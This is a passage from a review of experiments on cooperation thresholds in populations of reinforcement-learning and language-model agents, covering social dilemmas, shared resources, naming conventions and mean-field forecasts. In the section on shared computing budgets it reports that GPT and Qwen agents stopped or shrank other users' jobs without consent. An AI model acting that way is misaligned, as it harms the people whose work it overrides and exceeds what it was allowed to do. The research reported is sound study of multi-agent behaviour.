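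As r̂ increased, cooperation among reinforcement learning agents first appeared at about 0.534, whereas among agents that imitate their neighbours it appeared only at about 0.96. Cooperation among the learning agents rose sharply a second time at a higher r̂, from a medium to a high level. Near these transitions, frequent and rare contributors alternated in a chessboard pattern. This pattern helps cooperation to appear but obstructs the move to high cooperation, because it depends on some agents continuing to defect.

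Li and colleagues call both transitions abrupt, and they varied the population size to locate the second. But a sharp rise in average cooperation could be continuous, as it was for Szabó and Hauert's imitators in a similar game. Separate runs starting from high and low cooperation, at values on either side of 0.534, would show whether the learners' transition is also continuous.

Much smaller groups can give different results. Mintz and Fu (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, simulated five Q-learners with softmax choice and varied the learning rate and the discount factor between 0 and 1. At each combination they averaged 100 runs after 500 rounds. Even when each contribution of 1 returned only 0.9 to the contributor, agents with high learning rates and low discount factors contributed 85 percent of the time. As the softmax temperature increased,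 contributions rose and then fell towards 50 percent, the rate at which agents contribute when they choose at random.

Mintz and Fu report no jump, but averaging over 100 runs could hide one, and 500 rounds may be too few for the agents to settle. They warn that agents can fix on a strategy too early when rewards are large relative to the temperature. Some of the 85 percent may therefore reflect strategies that the agents adopted early and would abandon in longer runs.

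### A pattern with exceptions

In their 2026 review, Zheng and colleagues find that, across studies of Q-learners, cooperation is consistently highest when agents learn slowly and give a lot of weight to future rewards. One study of two agents varied these two settings and found regions of high cooperation, low cooperation and full defection. Slow learning and a high weight on future rewards also favour trust in a game where one player can invest in another, and fair offers in a game where two players divide a sum of money.

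The review also describes several populations that combine two ways of learning. These often cooperate more at an intermediate mixture than with either way of learning alone. Such a peak makes forecasting difficult because the trend on one side is the opposite of the trend on the other. In the study of conditional cooperators, for instance, cooperation improves throughout the increase in ρ from 0 to 0.3, but a further increase of 0.03 brings the population to the first jump.

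Memory may explain why Mintz and Fu found the opposite pattern. Their agents keep one estimate for contributing and one for defecting, regardless of what happened in the previous round, so they cannot learn to respond to cooperation with cooperation. In the lattice studies, concern for future rewards supports cooperation through that kind of response.

The evidence is also less varied than it may seem from the number of studies. The lattice studies of punishment, reputation, conditional cooperators and public goods share authors, some of whom also wrote the review. All four default to a learning rate of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a 1 percent exploration rate. Jumps occurred in different games at these settings, but it's unclear how common they are among Q-learners with other settings.

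### Scarcity and fighting in grid worlds

A table of Q-values is impractical when an agent sees an image of its surroundings, because almost every image is new. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that estimates each action's value from the image. In 2017 Leibo and colleagues used such networks in the game Gathering. Agents fired at rivals more often when apples grew back slowly or a hit removed a rival for longer.

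In their text, they don't report how many regrowth and removal times they tested or how many runs they did at each, and they describe more and less aggressive behaviour rather than a threshold. The differences in aggression appeared early in training and mostly persisted. These results are evidence that conditions affect the level of conflict, but they don't show that it changes abruptly.

Agents in Gathering were more aggressive when they had a higher discount factor, the reverse of the pattern among Q-learners on lattices. Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma brings an immediate reward and later losses. In Gathering, an agent has to spend time aiming at its rival and benefits only afterwards, when it has the apples to itself. A forecaster therefore needs to know when the rewards arrive to predict even the direction of the discount factor's effect.

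Leibo and colleagues also compared two network sizes in Gathering and in a second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are close by when one of them catches it. Larger networks produced more aggression in Gathering and more cooperation in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to larger networks being able to learn harder skills, since hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. They tested only two sizes, so the results show the direction of the effect but not whether behavior changes gradually or abruptly as networks grow.

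### Reducing a grid world to four payoffs

Leibo and colleagues also worked out which simple game these worlds resemble. For Gathering, they labelled agents cooperators if they were trained where apples were plentiful and removals short, and defectors if they were trained under the opposite conditions. They then let pairs of these agents play and averaged the rewards. Two cooperators give an estimate of R, two defectors give P, and a mixed pair gives S and T. They repeated this for each combination of apple regrowth and removal time.

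A set of payoffs counts as a social dilemma in their analysis if it meets four conditions:

- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S, so it also beats being exploited.
- 2R > T + S, so it beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- Either T > R, which makes defection tempting, or P > S, which makes cooperation risky.

In Gathering, most of the settings that passed were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack also produced stag hunts and games of chicken. In chicken, defecting against a cooperator gives a player the highest reward, but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both.

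This method takes little compute and can help decide where to look for jumps. If changing the bonus for hunting together turned Wolfpack from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, a second stable outcome could appear, so it would be worth doing runs from different starting points near the bonus value where the game changes. Leibo and colleagues did not use the method this way.

However, the reduction can't replace those runs. Cooperativeness in these worlds varies by degree, but the method keeps only agents at the two extremes, so the resulting game has two strategies even if trained agents could settle anywhere in between. The four payoffs also leave out how hard each strategy is to learn. Gathering and Wolfpack can both reduce to a prisoner's dilemma, yet a larger network has opposite effects in the two games.

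### A collapse during training

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) found a more dramatic change, but it happened during training rather than across a sweep. Their agents, in groups of twelve, also collect apples and can remove one another with a beam, though the apples grow back differently. An empty spot has a 10 percent chance of regrowing an apple each step if there are more than four apples nearby, a 1 percent chance if there are one or two, and no chance if there are none. An area picked bare stays bare until the game resets after about 1,000 steps.

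Apples remained plentiful for about the first 900 games, while the agents went from moving at random to gradually learning to go where apples were dense. Sustainability then dropped suddenly. Perolat and colleagues measure sustainability as the average step at which agents collect their apples, which would be 500 if they collected them evenly over 1,000 steps and 250 if the apples ran out halfway. At the worst point, the apples ran out about halfway through the game, and the agents collected fewer than half as many as when they moved at random.

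Fighting spread from about game 1,500. Agents first learned to remove rivals when apples were scarce, and later did so when apples were more plentiful too. Yet both sustainability and total rewards recovered, eventually rising slightly above their original levels. Each hit from an agent's beam took its target out of play for 25 steps, so fewer agents were harvesting at once and the apples could grow back. When the experimenters disabled the beam, the agents ended up harvesting much less sustainably.

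The collapse and the spread of fighting were therefore separate events, and a single measure of cooperation would not distinguish them. After game 1,500, the apple count showed a recovery while the hit count showed relations getting worse.

The incentives also changed as the agents became more skilled. Perolat and colleagues estimated what agents earn in groups with different numbers of beam users. After 3,000 games, an agent earned more by using the beam no matter how many others used it, although the group did best when seven of the twelve agents refrained. The payoffs followed a different pattern after 500 games, so measurements from early in training would have been a poor guide to the agents' later incentives.

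The rules of the environment stayed the same throughout, but the exploration rate, the share of actions taken at random, fell steadily from 100 to 10 percent. Agents that move randomly harvest inefficiently, which protects the apples. Part of the collapse could therefore come from this control parameter crossing a threshold, and part from the agents' growing skill. To separate the two, one could train groups at several fixed exploration rates and see whether and when each collapses.

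Newer agents have shown a similar rise and fall. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), agents trained with two comparison methods played Harvest, another game about a shared stock of apples. Their total reward climbed quickly to a peak, then dropped and levelled off well below it. By the end of training, hardly any apples were left when a game finished. Agents with an added preference for fairness and for others' welfare learned more slowly, but their total reward kept rising until training ended. The fall was gradual, and the experiment compared learning methods, so it provides no evidence about a threshold in any one parameter.

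### Maps from recent sweeps

*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the lattice studies. Weng and Lee had 900 agents on a 30 × 30 lattice play the prisoner's dilemma, all using a single deep Q-network. They varied the strength of exploration early in training and the harshness of the payoffs, which they set by jointly raising the temptation to defect and the loss from being exploited. After 95,000 steps they switched learning off and measured cooperation at a fixed temperature, so the results reflect what the network had learned rather than how many random actions the agents had taken during training.

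Cooperation collapsed as exploration increased, and harsher payoffs made the collapse worse. The boundary between cooperation and failure shifted systematically with the payoffs. Inside the network, situations calling for cooperation became harder to distinguish from those calling for defection, and the gap between the two estimated values shrank. Randomly dividing the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, reduced the problem, as did giving the network the stage of training and the current amount of exploration as inputs.

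Both remedies suggest that sharing a network is part of the cause. Separate Q-learners on a lattice can keep cooperating with their neighbours while agents elsewhere explore, but when all 900 agents share one network, an unlucky experience anywhere changes the estimates they all use. Weng and Lee find that populations settle at stable, low levels of cooperation, but the boundary on a map where cooperation collapses could mark either a true jump or a steep but continuous fall. Enlarging the lattice would be a weaker test of this than usual, because the added agents would share the same network.

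Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents on a grid that try to reach a single goal. Each agent earns 1 for arriving and loses a little for every step. Agents can get in one another's way, but none gains by exploiting the others, so this is a coordination problem and not a social dilemma. The two control parameters are the width of the grid (8, 16, 24 or 32 squares) and the share of squares with an agent (from about 3 to 50 percent). The sweep covers 19 combinations, with 50 runs each and populations of 2 to 288 agents.

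A game counts as a success only if every agent arrives. On small, sparse grids, the agents often succeeded and their learning was stable. The success rate fell sharply towards zero as density increased, and it was also lower on larger grids. Between the regions of frequent and near-zero success, Yamaguchi found a fragile zone where coordination repeatedly formed and broke down during training. The paper likens these three regions to the phases of a physical system.

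Fifty runs per setting is a good number, but each density is twice the last, so a smooth decline could easily fit between two neighbouring values. The measure of success also exaggerates the drop because it requires every agent to arrive. If each agent independently had a 99 percent chance of arriving, all of them would arrive in 98 percent of games with 2 agents and in about 6 percent of games with 288. Training also lasts at most 1,500 games in every setting, so some of the failures on large grids may be due to unfinished learning.

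The boundaries between the regions depend partly on definitions. Yamaguchi sets the cutoffs for success and stability at the 60th percentile of the 19 settings, so roughly 40 percent of settings will lie above each cutoff even if performance declines in a straight line. The fragile zone consists of the settings closest to where the two cutoffs meet.

Another experiment suggests a cause for the pattern. Although the title calls the agents independent, they share one network, and each gives it a label identifying itself. Without the labels, success no longer varied with density and the three regions disappeared. The labels let the agents develop different roles, which seem to be necessary for coordination in this task. The map therefore reflects this particular network design as much as crowding.

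Simpler games allow much finer spacing. *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026) sweeps two-player games over 100 values of the strength of coupling between the players' strategies, with 20 random starts at each value. The threshold is the first value at which average cooperation exceeds 50 percent. This locates the threshold to within about 0.015, but it doesn't show that the shift is abrupt, because a smooth rise from low to high cooperation also crosses 50 percent. The spread across starts is more informative. The standard deviation would be 0.5 if half the runs ended in full cooperation and half in full defection, but close to zero if every run ended near 50 percent.

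## Do populations of language-model agents have thresholds?

Populations of language-model agents have clear thresholds in games where everyone gains by agreeing, such as choosing a common word. There is less evidence of thresholds in social dilemmas. In one sweep, welfare dropped steeply as the share of agents with cooperative instructions fell. In another, the best choice changed abruptly with the level of risk, but most models' behaviour did not. Most of the other experiments compared only a few conditions.

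### How agents with fixed weights adapt

A Q-learner revises its estimates after every action. In these experiments nobody retrains the language models, so rewards don't change them. An agent's behaviour can still change because its prompt contains a record of earlier rounds. A model can also write a strategy in advance that responds to other players' actions. In some simulations, users copy the models and instructions of users who earn more.

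None of these processes adjusts a Q-value slightly after each reward. Raising a language model's sampling temperature makes its choices more random, but the model doesn't use the extra variety to correct an estimate. The thresholds calculated for Q-learners therefore don't automatically apply to language-model agents.

Many of these populations also consist of copies of one model. Copies that read the same text respond with the same probabilities, so a small change in a shared text can change how all of them behave at once. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents sent jobs to two simulated servers. One server had recovered from a failure, but a delayed status report still listed it as unavailable. When no agent had yet tried the recovered server, none of the agents built on Claude Haiku 5.5 chose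 it under the standard instructions. With 69 more words explaining that the server could recover, 99 percent chose it. With a more compact status report, the same addition raised the share to only 1 percent.

This shift looks like a jump, but it involves no feedback between agents, because each agent chose without seeing the others' choices. A forecaster could find such a threshold by testing a single agent many times. When agents run together, such feedback can create further thresholds that don't appear in tests of a single agent.

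Agents can also waste resources by moving together. Ezaki and colleagues showed the nine remaining Haiku agents in each of 24 groups a record of a successful job, and in every group all nine chose the recovered server. That server could handle six jobs, while the other server, which could have handled two more, went unused. This was a coordination failure rather than a social dilemma, because an agent that switched servers would have helped both itself and the group.

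### Written strategies and a steep collapse

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for repeated social dilemmas and translate them into code. They asked the models for either a collective or a selfish strategy. The code runs without further calls to the model, so they could simulate groups of up to 256 agents.

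Willis and colleagues used the share of collective strategies in a group as their control parameter, in a public goods game that multiplied the common pool by 2. For groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, they simulated 200 random groups at each mixture over 20 rounds. With strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, welfare collapsed when around 40 percent of the group was collective. With strategies written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, welfare stayed fairly high even in entirely selfish groups, because many of the selfish strategies began by cooperating.

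The code of GPT's most typical collective and selfish strategies shows how such a collapse can be a true jump. The collective strategy cooperates in the first round and continues as long as at least half of the group cooperated in the previous round. The selfish strategy defects at first, cooperates after two rounds in which at least half of the others cooperated, and defects again in the last round.

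In a group with only these two strategies, the outcome depends on the first round. If at least half of the agents are collective, everyone cooperates from round 3 to round 19, but if slightly fewer than half are, nobody cooperates after round 1. Average cooperation over the 20 rounds therefore jumps from about 2.5 percent to 92.5 percent when the collective share reaches half.

Full cooperation and full defection would each sustain itself on either side of this threshold, whatever the mixture of agents, until the last round or so. The share of collective agents matters because it sets how many agents cooperate at the start. A group that was already cooperating could therefore keep cooperating with a mixture that would prevent a new group from ever starting to cooperate.

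The full sets of strategies are more varied, and some strategies cooperate at random, which would spread the collapse over a range of mixtures. Willis and colleagues plot average welfare at each mixture. The averages show where welfare falls most steeply, but we would need a histogram of individual groups to see whether the groups ended at two separate levels.

In another of their games, every member receives a benefit if at least half of the group contributes, and nothing otherwise. In large groups, this rule itself makes the chance of success rise steeply as agents become more likely to contribute. Suppose each agent contributes independently with the same probability. Raising that probability from 45 to 55 percent increases the chance of success from 61 to 76 percent in a group of 4, but from 6 to 95 percent in a group of 256. Willis and colleagues found that outcomes deteriorated faster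 in larger groups with selfish majorities, which could happen even if the agents had no influence on one another.

### A jump in the incentives but not in behaviour

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested a range of conditions on both sides of a threshold they could calculate in advance. Six copies of a model each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 of them to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, the agents keep what they have left; otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability p.

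If each agent contributes an equal share of 20 from its 40, each keeps the other 20. If none contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, where p is the risk of losing all 40. These amounts are equal at p = 0.5, so the group's best choice jumps from contributing nothing to contributing 20 each when the risk passes 0.5. Huynh and colleagues tested five models at 11 risk levels from 0 to 1, with ten games at each.

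Four of the models contributed about 20 units at every positive risk, and their average contributions above and below the threshold differed by at most 0.2 units. The fifth, Grok 4.20, usually contributed far more than its share. Four of the five contributed even at zero risk, where contributing only loses money. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of the games at 90 percent risk and in none at 10 percent.

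When Huynh and colleagues asked in a separate question which choice had the higher payoff, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite usually answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, but their contributions hardly changed. An inability to compare the payoffs therefore doesn't explain the steady contributions of these three models. Strong risk aversion could explain equal contributions at all positive risks, but not why models contributed at zero risk.

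Luna's contribution did change sharply once, from nothing at zero risk to its usual 20 units at 10 percent risk. There might be a threshold between these values, or Luna might simply respond the same way to any risk above zero. Tests at 1, 2 and 5 percent would help show which explanation is right.

The agents' response to risk also depended on the prompt. When Huynh and colleagues used neutral wording and told each agent that only its own payoff mattered, Luna contributed 0.2 units at zero risk, 7.7 at 10 percent and 20.1 at 90 percent. Claude and Gemini stopped contributing at zero risk but still contributed about 20 units at 10 percent. A threshold measured with one prompt may therefore move or disappear with another.

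Replacing a single agent could matter more than changing the risk. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen3-235B agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the pool at 118, just short of the target. A plot of success rates would therefore show a sharp drop, even though cooperation, measured by total contributions, had fallen by less than 2 percent.

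### Larger groups and larger populations

Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who imitate one another. In each generation, users play in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compares payoffs with another user and may copy that user's choice of model and attitude. The probability of copying follows the same formula that Szabó and Fáth used for imitators on a lattice. Occasional random changes keep other choices available. The table gives averages from the end of 100 runs of 2,000 generations each. Welfare runs from 0 percent for the worst possible total payoff to 100 percent for the best.

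| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common-pool resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Even the 23 percent is a poor result, since a group of 64 in that game scores 24 percent when nobody contributes. The lowest score goes instead to a group that falls one contributor short.

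However, agents in the larger group also had a stronger incentive to defect. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of 4, but only about 3 percent in a group of 64. An experiment that raised the multiplier along with the group size could separate the effect of group size from the effect of incentives. With only two group sizes, it's also impossible to tell whether cooperation declines gradually or drops at a threshold between them.

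Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six players and varied the size of the population they were drawn from. They measured what each model earned when two models shared a group, then calculated which model would spread by imitation. In a population of six, selection favoured Qwen, which contributed least. At 90 percent risk, the models favoured by selection reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent for models chosen at random. Once the population reached seven or eight, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

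The winner changes because an agent that contributes less always earns more on average than the others in its own group, unless a catastrophe is certain and everyone loses everything. In a larger population, agents also compare themselves with members of other groups, so belonging to a group that often fails becomes a disadvantage. Larger groups and larger populations can therefore have opposite effects on cooperation. The switch at seven or eight was calculated by assuming that new models arrive rarely. The winner was not stable when selection was weak or when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the competing models.

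### Shared stocks and shared budgets

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents harvested a renewable stock without being told how their actions translated into payoffs. They could punish one another, read about their peers' results and vote on a shared norm. Most populations in preliminary runs collapsed by about round 50, so the experimenters stopped all later runs at that point.

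A run counted as collapsed when the stock fell below a minimum or the first agent starved, so a population could fail by harvesting too little as well as too much. With fast regrowth, populations of DeepSeek-R1 agents often lasted all 50 rounds, while those of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30. Removing both the vote and the information about peers shortened average survival to 16 rounds, and restoring only the vote raised it to 27.

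The stock also has a threshold. If agents take a fixed share of it each round and the rest can grow by at most a fraction r, the stock survives only if that share is below r/(1 + r). The limit is 17 percent at the slower growth rate that Gupta and colleagues used (r = 0.2) and 37.5 percent at the faster one (r = 0.6). As the share harvested approaches this limit, the long-run stock falls continuously to zero. At the slower rate, a group taking 18 percent is past the threshold, but once the stock is low, it takes about 43 rounds to halve. Researchers running a 50-round experiment could easily mistake this for sustainable use.

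Gupta and colleagues tested seven language models at these two growth rates with three mixtures of altruistic and selfish starting norms, ten times each. That is enough to compare models but not to locate a threshold. They varied regrowth and punishment more finely only in simulations of rule-based agents.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different user, across 77 scenarios in four environments. In one environment, researchers' agents share a computing budget too small to run every job. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving all the users achieved 64 percent of the best possible value. Teams with one Opus agent per user achieved 30 percent when the agents could message one another and 7 percent when they could not.

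Some teams also came into conflict. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus agents never did. The runs with conflict usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a measure of total output would miss the conflict.

Paliskara and colleagues tested teams of 4, 8 and 16 agents. Between the smallest and largest teams, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6-sol. That is a change from 2.6 to 1.6 agents per team for Sonnet and from 3.3 to 4 for GPT. If only a few agents act regardless of team size, the active share falls gradually as teams grow, without any threshold. The study used only these three sizes, with different scenarios at each, so its results can't show whether there is a threshold.

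### Wars that begin at once

In Chupilkin's attack-or-restrain games, there was almost nothing to observe before a war. In two-agent games without communication or a known end, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period. With communication, 33 of 34 did. An agent that attacks in the first period has not yet seen the others act, so its decision depends on the model and the prompt rather than on tension that built up during the game. Predicting these wars would require running the same game many times beforehand.

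With three agents, 6 of 65 wars started after the first period. When two agents knew that the game would last ten periods, 20 of 80 wars did, although only one started in the last period. Many agents reasoned backwards from the known end and concluded that they should attack immediately.

The overall war rates also combine models that behaved very differently. In the basic two-agent game, Anthropic's Sonnet fought no wars in 20 games, while the other three models together fought 52 in 60. When Chupilkin added a third agent, Sonnet's war rate rose to 30 percent. Sonnet had never attacked in the basic game, so having one more possible attacker is a poor explanation for the rise by itself, and the third agent probably changed Sonnet's behaviour.

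These were four separate conditions, with 20 games per model in each. The prompt ranked the outcomes without giving them numerical values, so the temptation payoff could not be raised in small steps. Using numerical payoffs and varying them in small steps, or adding agents one at a time, would turn the experiment into a sweep.

### Agreeing on a word

Thresholds are clearer when agents only need to agree. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) used a naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and try to choose the same name. Once a population had settled on one of two names, it kept that name indefinitely. The experimenters then added committed agents that always used the other name. When the committed group reached a critical size, the whole population switched.

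The critical share ranged from 2 percent for one Llama model to 67 percent for another. Names that the population was more likely to adopt initially took a larger committed group to overturn. In populations of Llama 3.1 70B, one name was so weak that agents abandoned it without any committed group. For comparison, *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) cites a critical share of 25 percent in controlled experiments with people and 10 percent in a simple mathematical model.

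Measured thresholds can depend on how long the experiment runs. In Shymanski, Springer and Sen's *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), committed agents move around a network of agents that follow the local majority. With many settings, the whole population switched if the simulation ran long enough. A committed share that seems too small in a short run may therefore just need more time. These agents follow fixed rules, so the result is a reason for care in measuring thresholds but isn't evidence about language models.

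Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, varied the population size instead. Their agents remember five interactions, so there are 1,365 possible memories when there are two words. They recorded each model's choice probabilities for every memory and used these in the simulations instead of calling the model each time, which let them study populations of about 10,000 agents.

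In small populations, early chance events often decide which word wins. As the population grows, one word wins more often, until it wins every time. In one example with GPT-4o, the stronger word won 63, 72, 98 and then 100 percent of runs as the population grew. The population size at which one word always won ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words. Group size could also reverse a preference, as when individual Llama agents favoured one word of a pair but groups of six or more favoured the other.

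For many pairs, agreement on either word is stable, but large populations end up agreeing on the same one because random differences average out, as they did among Wolfe and Plotkin's learners. A stable state therefore doesn't have to disappear at this critical size. The measured size depends on the number of runs, since an experimenter can easily miss a rare run that ends in agreement on the weaker word.

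Agreeing on a word differs from cooperating when there is a temptation to defect. In the game that Flint and colleagues used, two agents each earn 100 points if their words match and lose 50 if they don't. If a share q of the population uses word A, choosing A earns 150q − 50 on average and choosing B earns 100 − 150q, so A is better when q is above one half and B is better when q is below it. Each word therefore sustains itself once most agents use it, and the stag hunt has two stable outcomes for the same reason. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defecting earns more however many others cooperate.

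A committed minority that always uses a new word gives others a reason to adopt it, but in a social dilemma, others can exploit a minority that always cooperates. Huynh and colleagues saw something like this when they grouped other models with the generous Grok agents. Most models contributed less as the number of Grok agents rose from one to five. With five Grok agents, Luna contributed 10.5 units instead of its usual 20. A committed minority should therefore tip a population into cooperation only if something else, such as punishment or reputation, makes cooperation worthwhile once enough agents cooperate.

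### How finely each study varied its conditions

| Study | What varied | Values | Evidence about a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues, mixtures | Share of collective strategies | Many in large groups | Steep collapse near 40% for two models; jump or slope unclear |
| Willis and colleagues, imitation | Group size | 2 | Large difference, no location |
| Huynh and colleagues, play | Risk of catastrophe | 11 | Almost no response at the calculated threshold |
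| Huynh and colleagues, selection | Population size | Single-agent steps near the switch | Calculated switch at 7 or 8 agents |
| Gupta and colleagues | Regrowth, starting norms | 2 and 3 | Comparison only |
| Paliskara and colleagues | Team size | 3 | Comparison only |
| Chupilkin | Rules of the game | 4 conditions | Comparison only |
| Ezaki and colleagues | Instructions, report layout | A few of each | Comparison only |
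| Ashery and colleagues | Committed share | Enough to locate tipping | Tipping at 2% to 67% |
| Flint and colleagues | Population size | Many, up to about 10,000 | Size beyond which one word always wins |

None of the social dilemma experiments moved a parameter up and then back down within a run, so they provide no direct evidence of hysteresis. One obstacle is the amount of computation required. According to Paliskara and colleagues, running 74 of their scenarios once each with teams of Opus agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), or about 46 million per run. At that rate, the adaptive sweep outlined earlier, with 60 runs at each of 53 parameter values, would need about 146 billion tokens for a single team size.

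Written strategies and stored choice probabilities make such sweeps practical because the experimenters call the model only once for each strategy or memory. But these agents can respond only to what the code or the list of memories includes. An agent that reads messages, inspects files and negotiates with other users' agents has far too many possible histories to record in advance.

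## Can a threshold be calculated before the population is run?

Researchers have calculated thresholds in advance quite accurately for agents that follow fixed rules and, in one case, for Q-learners. Calculations for language-model agents are less reliable. In one set of experiments, the measured threshold was up to 2.8 times the predicted one when agents chose what to tell each other.

The methods follow the same steps. The forecaster measures or assumes how one agent responds to its surroundings, builds a simplified model of many such agents, and solves it for the conditions at which a stable state appears or disappears. The forecaster then compares the answer with runs of the full population. The benefit-to-cost rule for networks was derived this way, using an assumed rule for how agents copy their neighbours. The methods differ mainly in how much detail the simplified model includes.

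### How one agent responds to a majority

The simplest method is the mean-field approximation. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) applies it to groups of language-model agents that each hold one of two arbitrarily named opinions. One agent at a time sees a list of everyone else's opinions and chooses its own. Neither opinion is better, and nobody rewards the agents for agreeing.

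Let m be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. Nine of the ten models tested, all from 2023 and 2024, closely followed the rule

probability of choosing the first opinion = (tanh(βm) + 1) / 2

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The formula has the same shape as softmax choice. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. When the group is almost evenly split, each extra percentage point of support for an opinion adds about β points to the chance that an agent chooses it.

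Suppose 60 percent of a group holds the first opinion, so that m = 0.2. If β = 0.8, an agent chooses that opinion with probability 58 percent. That is below the opinion's current 60 percent support, so the majority shrinks until the group is evenly split. If β = 1.5, the probability is 65 percent and the majority grows. It stops growing when m = tanh(βm), which gives m = 0.86, or 93 percent of agents holding the first opinion.

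The threshold is at β = 1. The transition is continuous, with the margin m rising to 0.17 at β = 1.01 and 0.50 at β = 1.1.

This result depends on the two opinions being equally attractive. De Marzo and colleagues removed the models' slight preferences by randomly swapping the names, but the preference for "yes" over "no" was too strong to remove this way. Adding a constant h to βm in the formula represents such a preference. At β = 1.5, agreement on the less attractive opinion is stable only while h is below about 0.21. At that limit, an agent facing an even split chooses the more attractive opinion about 60 percent of the time. Once h passes the limit, support for the less attractive opinion drops from 79 percent to 4 percent. The same response rule therefore produces a kink when the majority force varies and a jump when the preference varies. Cooperation and defection are rarely equally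 attractive, so the second case is closer to a social dilemma.

Flint and colleagues made a similar calculation for their word-choosing agents, tracking the share of the population with each possible memory. They checked whether dissent would spread or disappear when all but a few agents agreed. For Llama agents choosing between "less" and "more", dissent spread whichever word the majority used, which explains why large populations stayed mixed. This calculation requires only the model's choice probabilities, so it can be done before running a population. But it assumes an infinitely large population, and the researchers still had to run simulations to find the population size at which one word always wins.

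### Why large groups fail to agree

A majority force β above 1 produces a majority, but not necessarily full agreement. When almost everyone agrees, each agent still picks the other opinion with probability of about exp(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × exp(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number falls below one when β exceeds ln(N)/2, which is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. At lower β, full agreement happens only by rare coincidence, and the expected wait for it grows exponentially with group size.

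De Marzo and colleagues found that β usually falls as the group grows. The critical group size is the size at which β drops below ln(N)/2. They estimated it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. In simulations with the first two models, the time to agree rose steeply as groups approached these sizes. GPT-4 Turbo groups agreed about as fast as the theory predicts for β = 3.75, although they ran the largest group, of 1,000 agents, only once.

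*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) investigates why β falls. GPT-4o always followed a 75–25 percent majority, however long the list of opinions, but it followed narrow majorities less reliably in long lists. When Itkin added the number of supporters of each opinion to the prompt, β stopped falling and the critical group size disappeared. Itkin concludes that the critical size reflects how well an agent reads a list of opinions.

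Two other results complicate this explanation. GPT-4o's answers didn't get worse as the list grew when Itkin asked only which opinion was more common, and De Marzo and colleagues found little change in simple counting tasks. The models may be able to read a long list but fail to count carefully when asked to choose an opinion. Either way, one extra sentence in the prompt removed the threshold.

The estimates also depend on what counts as agreement. Itkin uses a lasting majority, which requires β to stay above 1, and puts GPT-4o's critical size at about 900 rather than 80. For a DeepSeek model, β stayed near 1.9 at every group size, so Itkin reports no size limit. Under the stricter criterion of full agreement, groups of more than about 45 DeepSeek agents would rarely succeed and would settle with about 97 percent of agents on one side.

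Measuring β precisely enough takes many queries. Suppose a forecaster collects 1,000 answers when 40 percent of the group supports an opinion and another 1,000 when 60 percent does, then estimates β from the difference. The standard error is about 0.11, so the forecaster could mistake a group that stays evenly split at β = 1 for one that settles at 75 percent on one side at β = 1.1.

### When the population average is not enough

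Itkin argues that the accuracy of a mean-field approximation depends on what agents see. If they all react to the same population-wide figure, such as an inflation rate, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. If members of a community share a signal that other communities don't see, the error levels off as N grows. Itkin tested this with 13 sets of responses from models made by five companies, and 12 behaved as predicted. When agents see only their neighbours, the calculation has to include which agents are neighbours.

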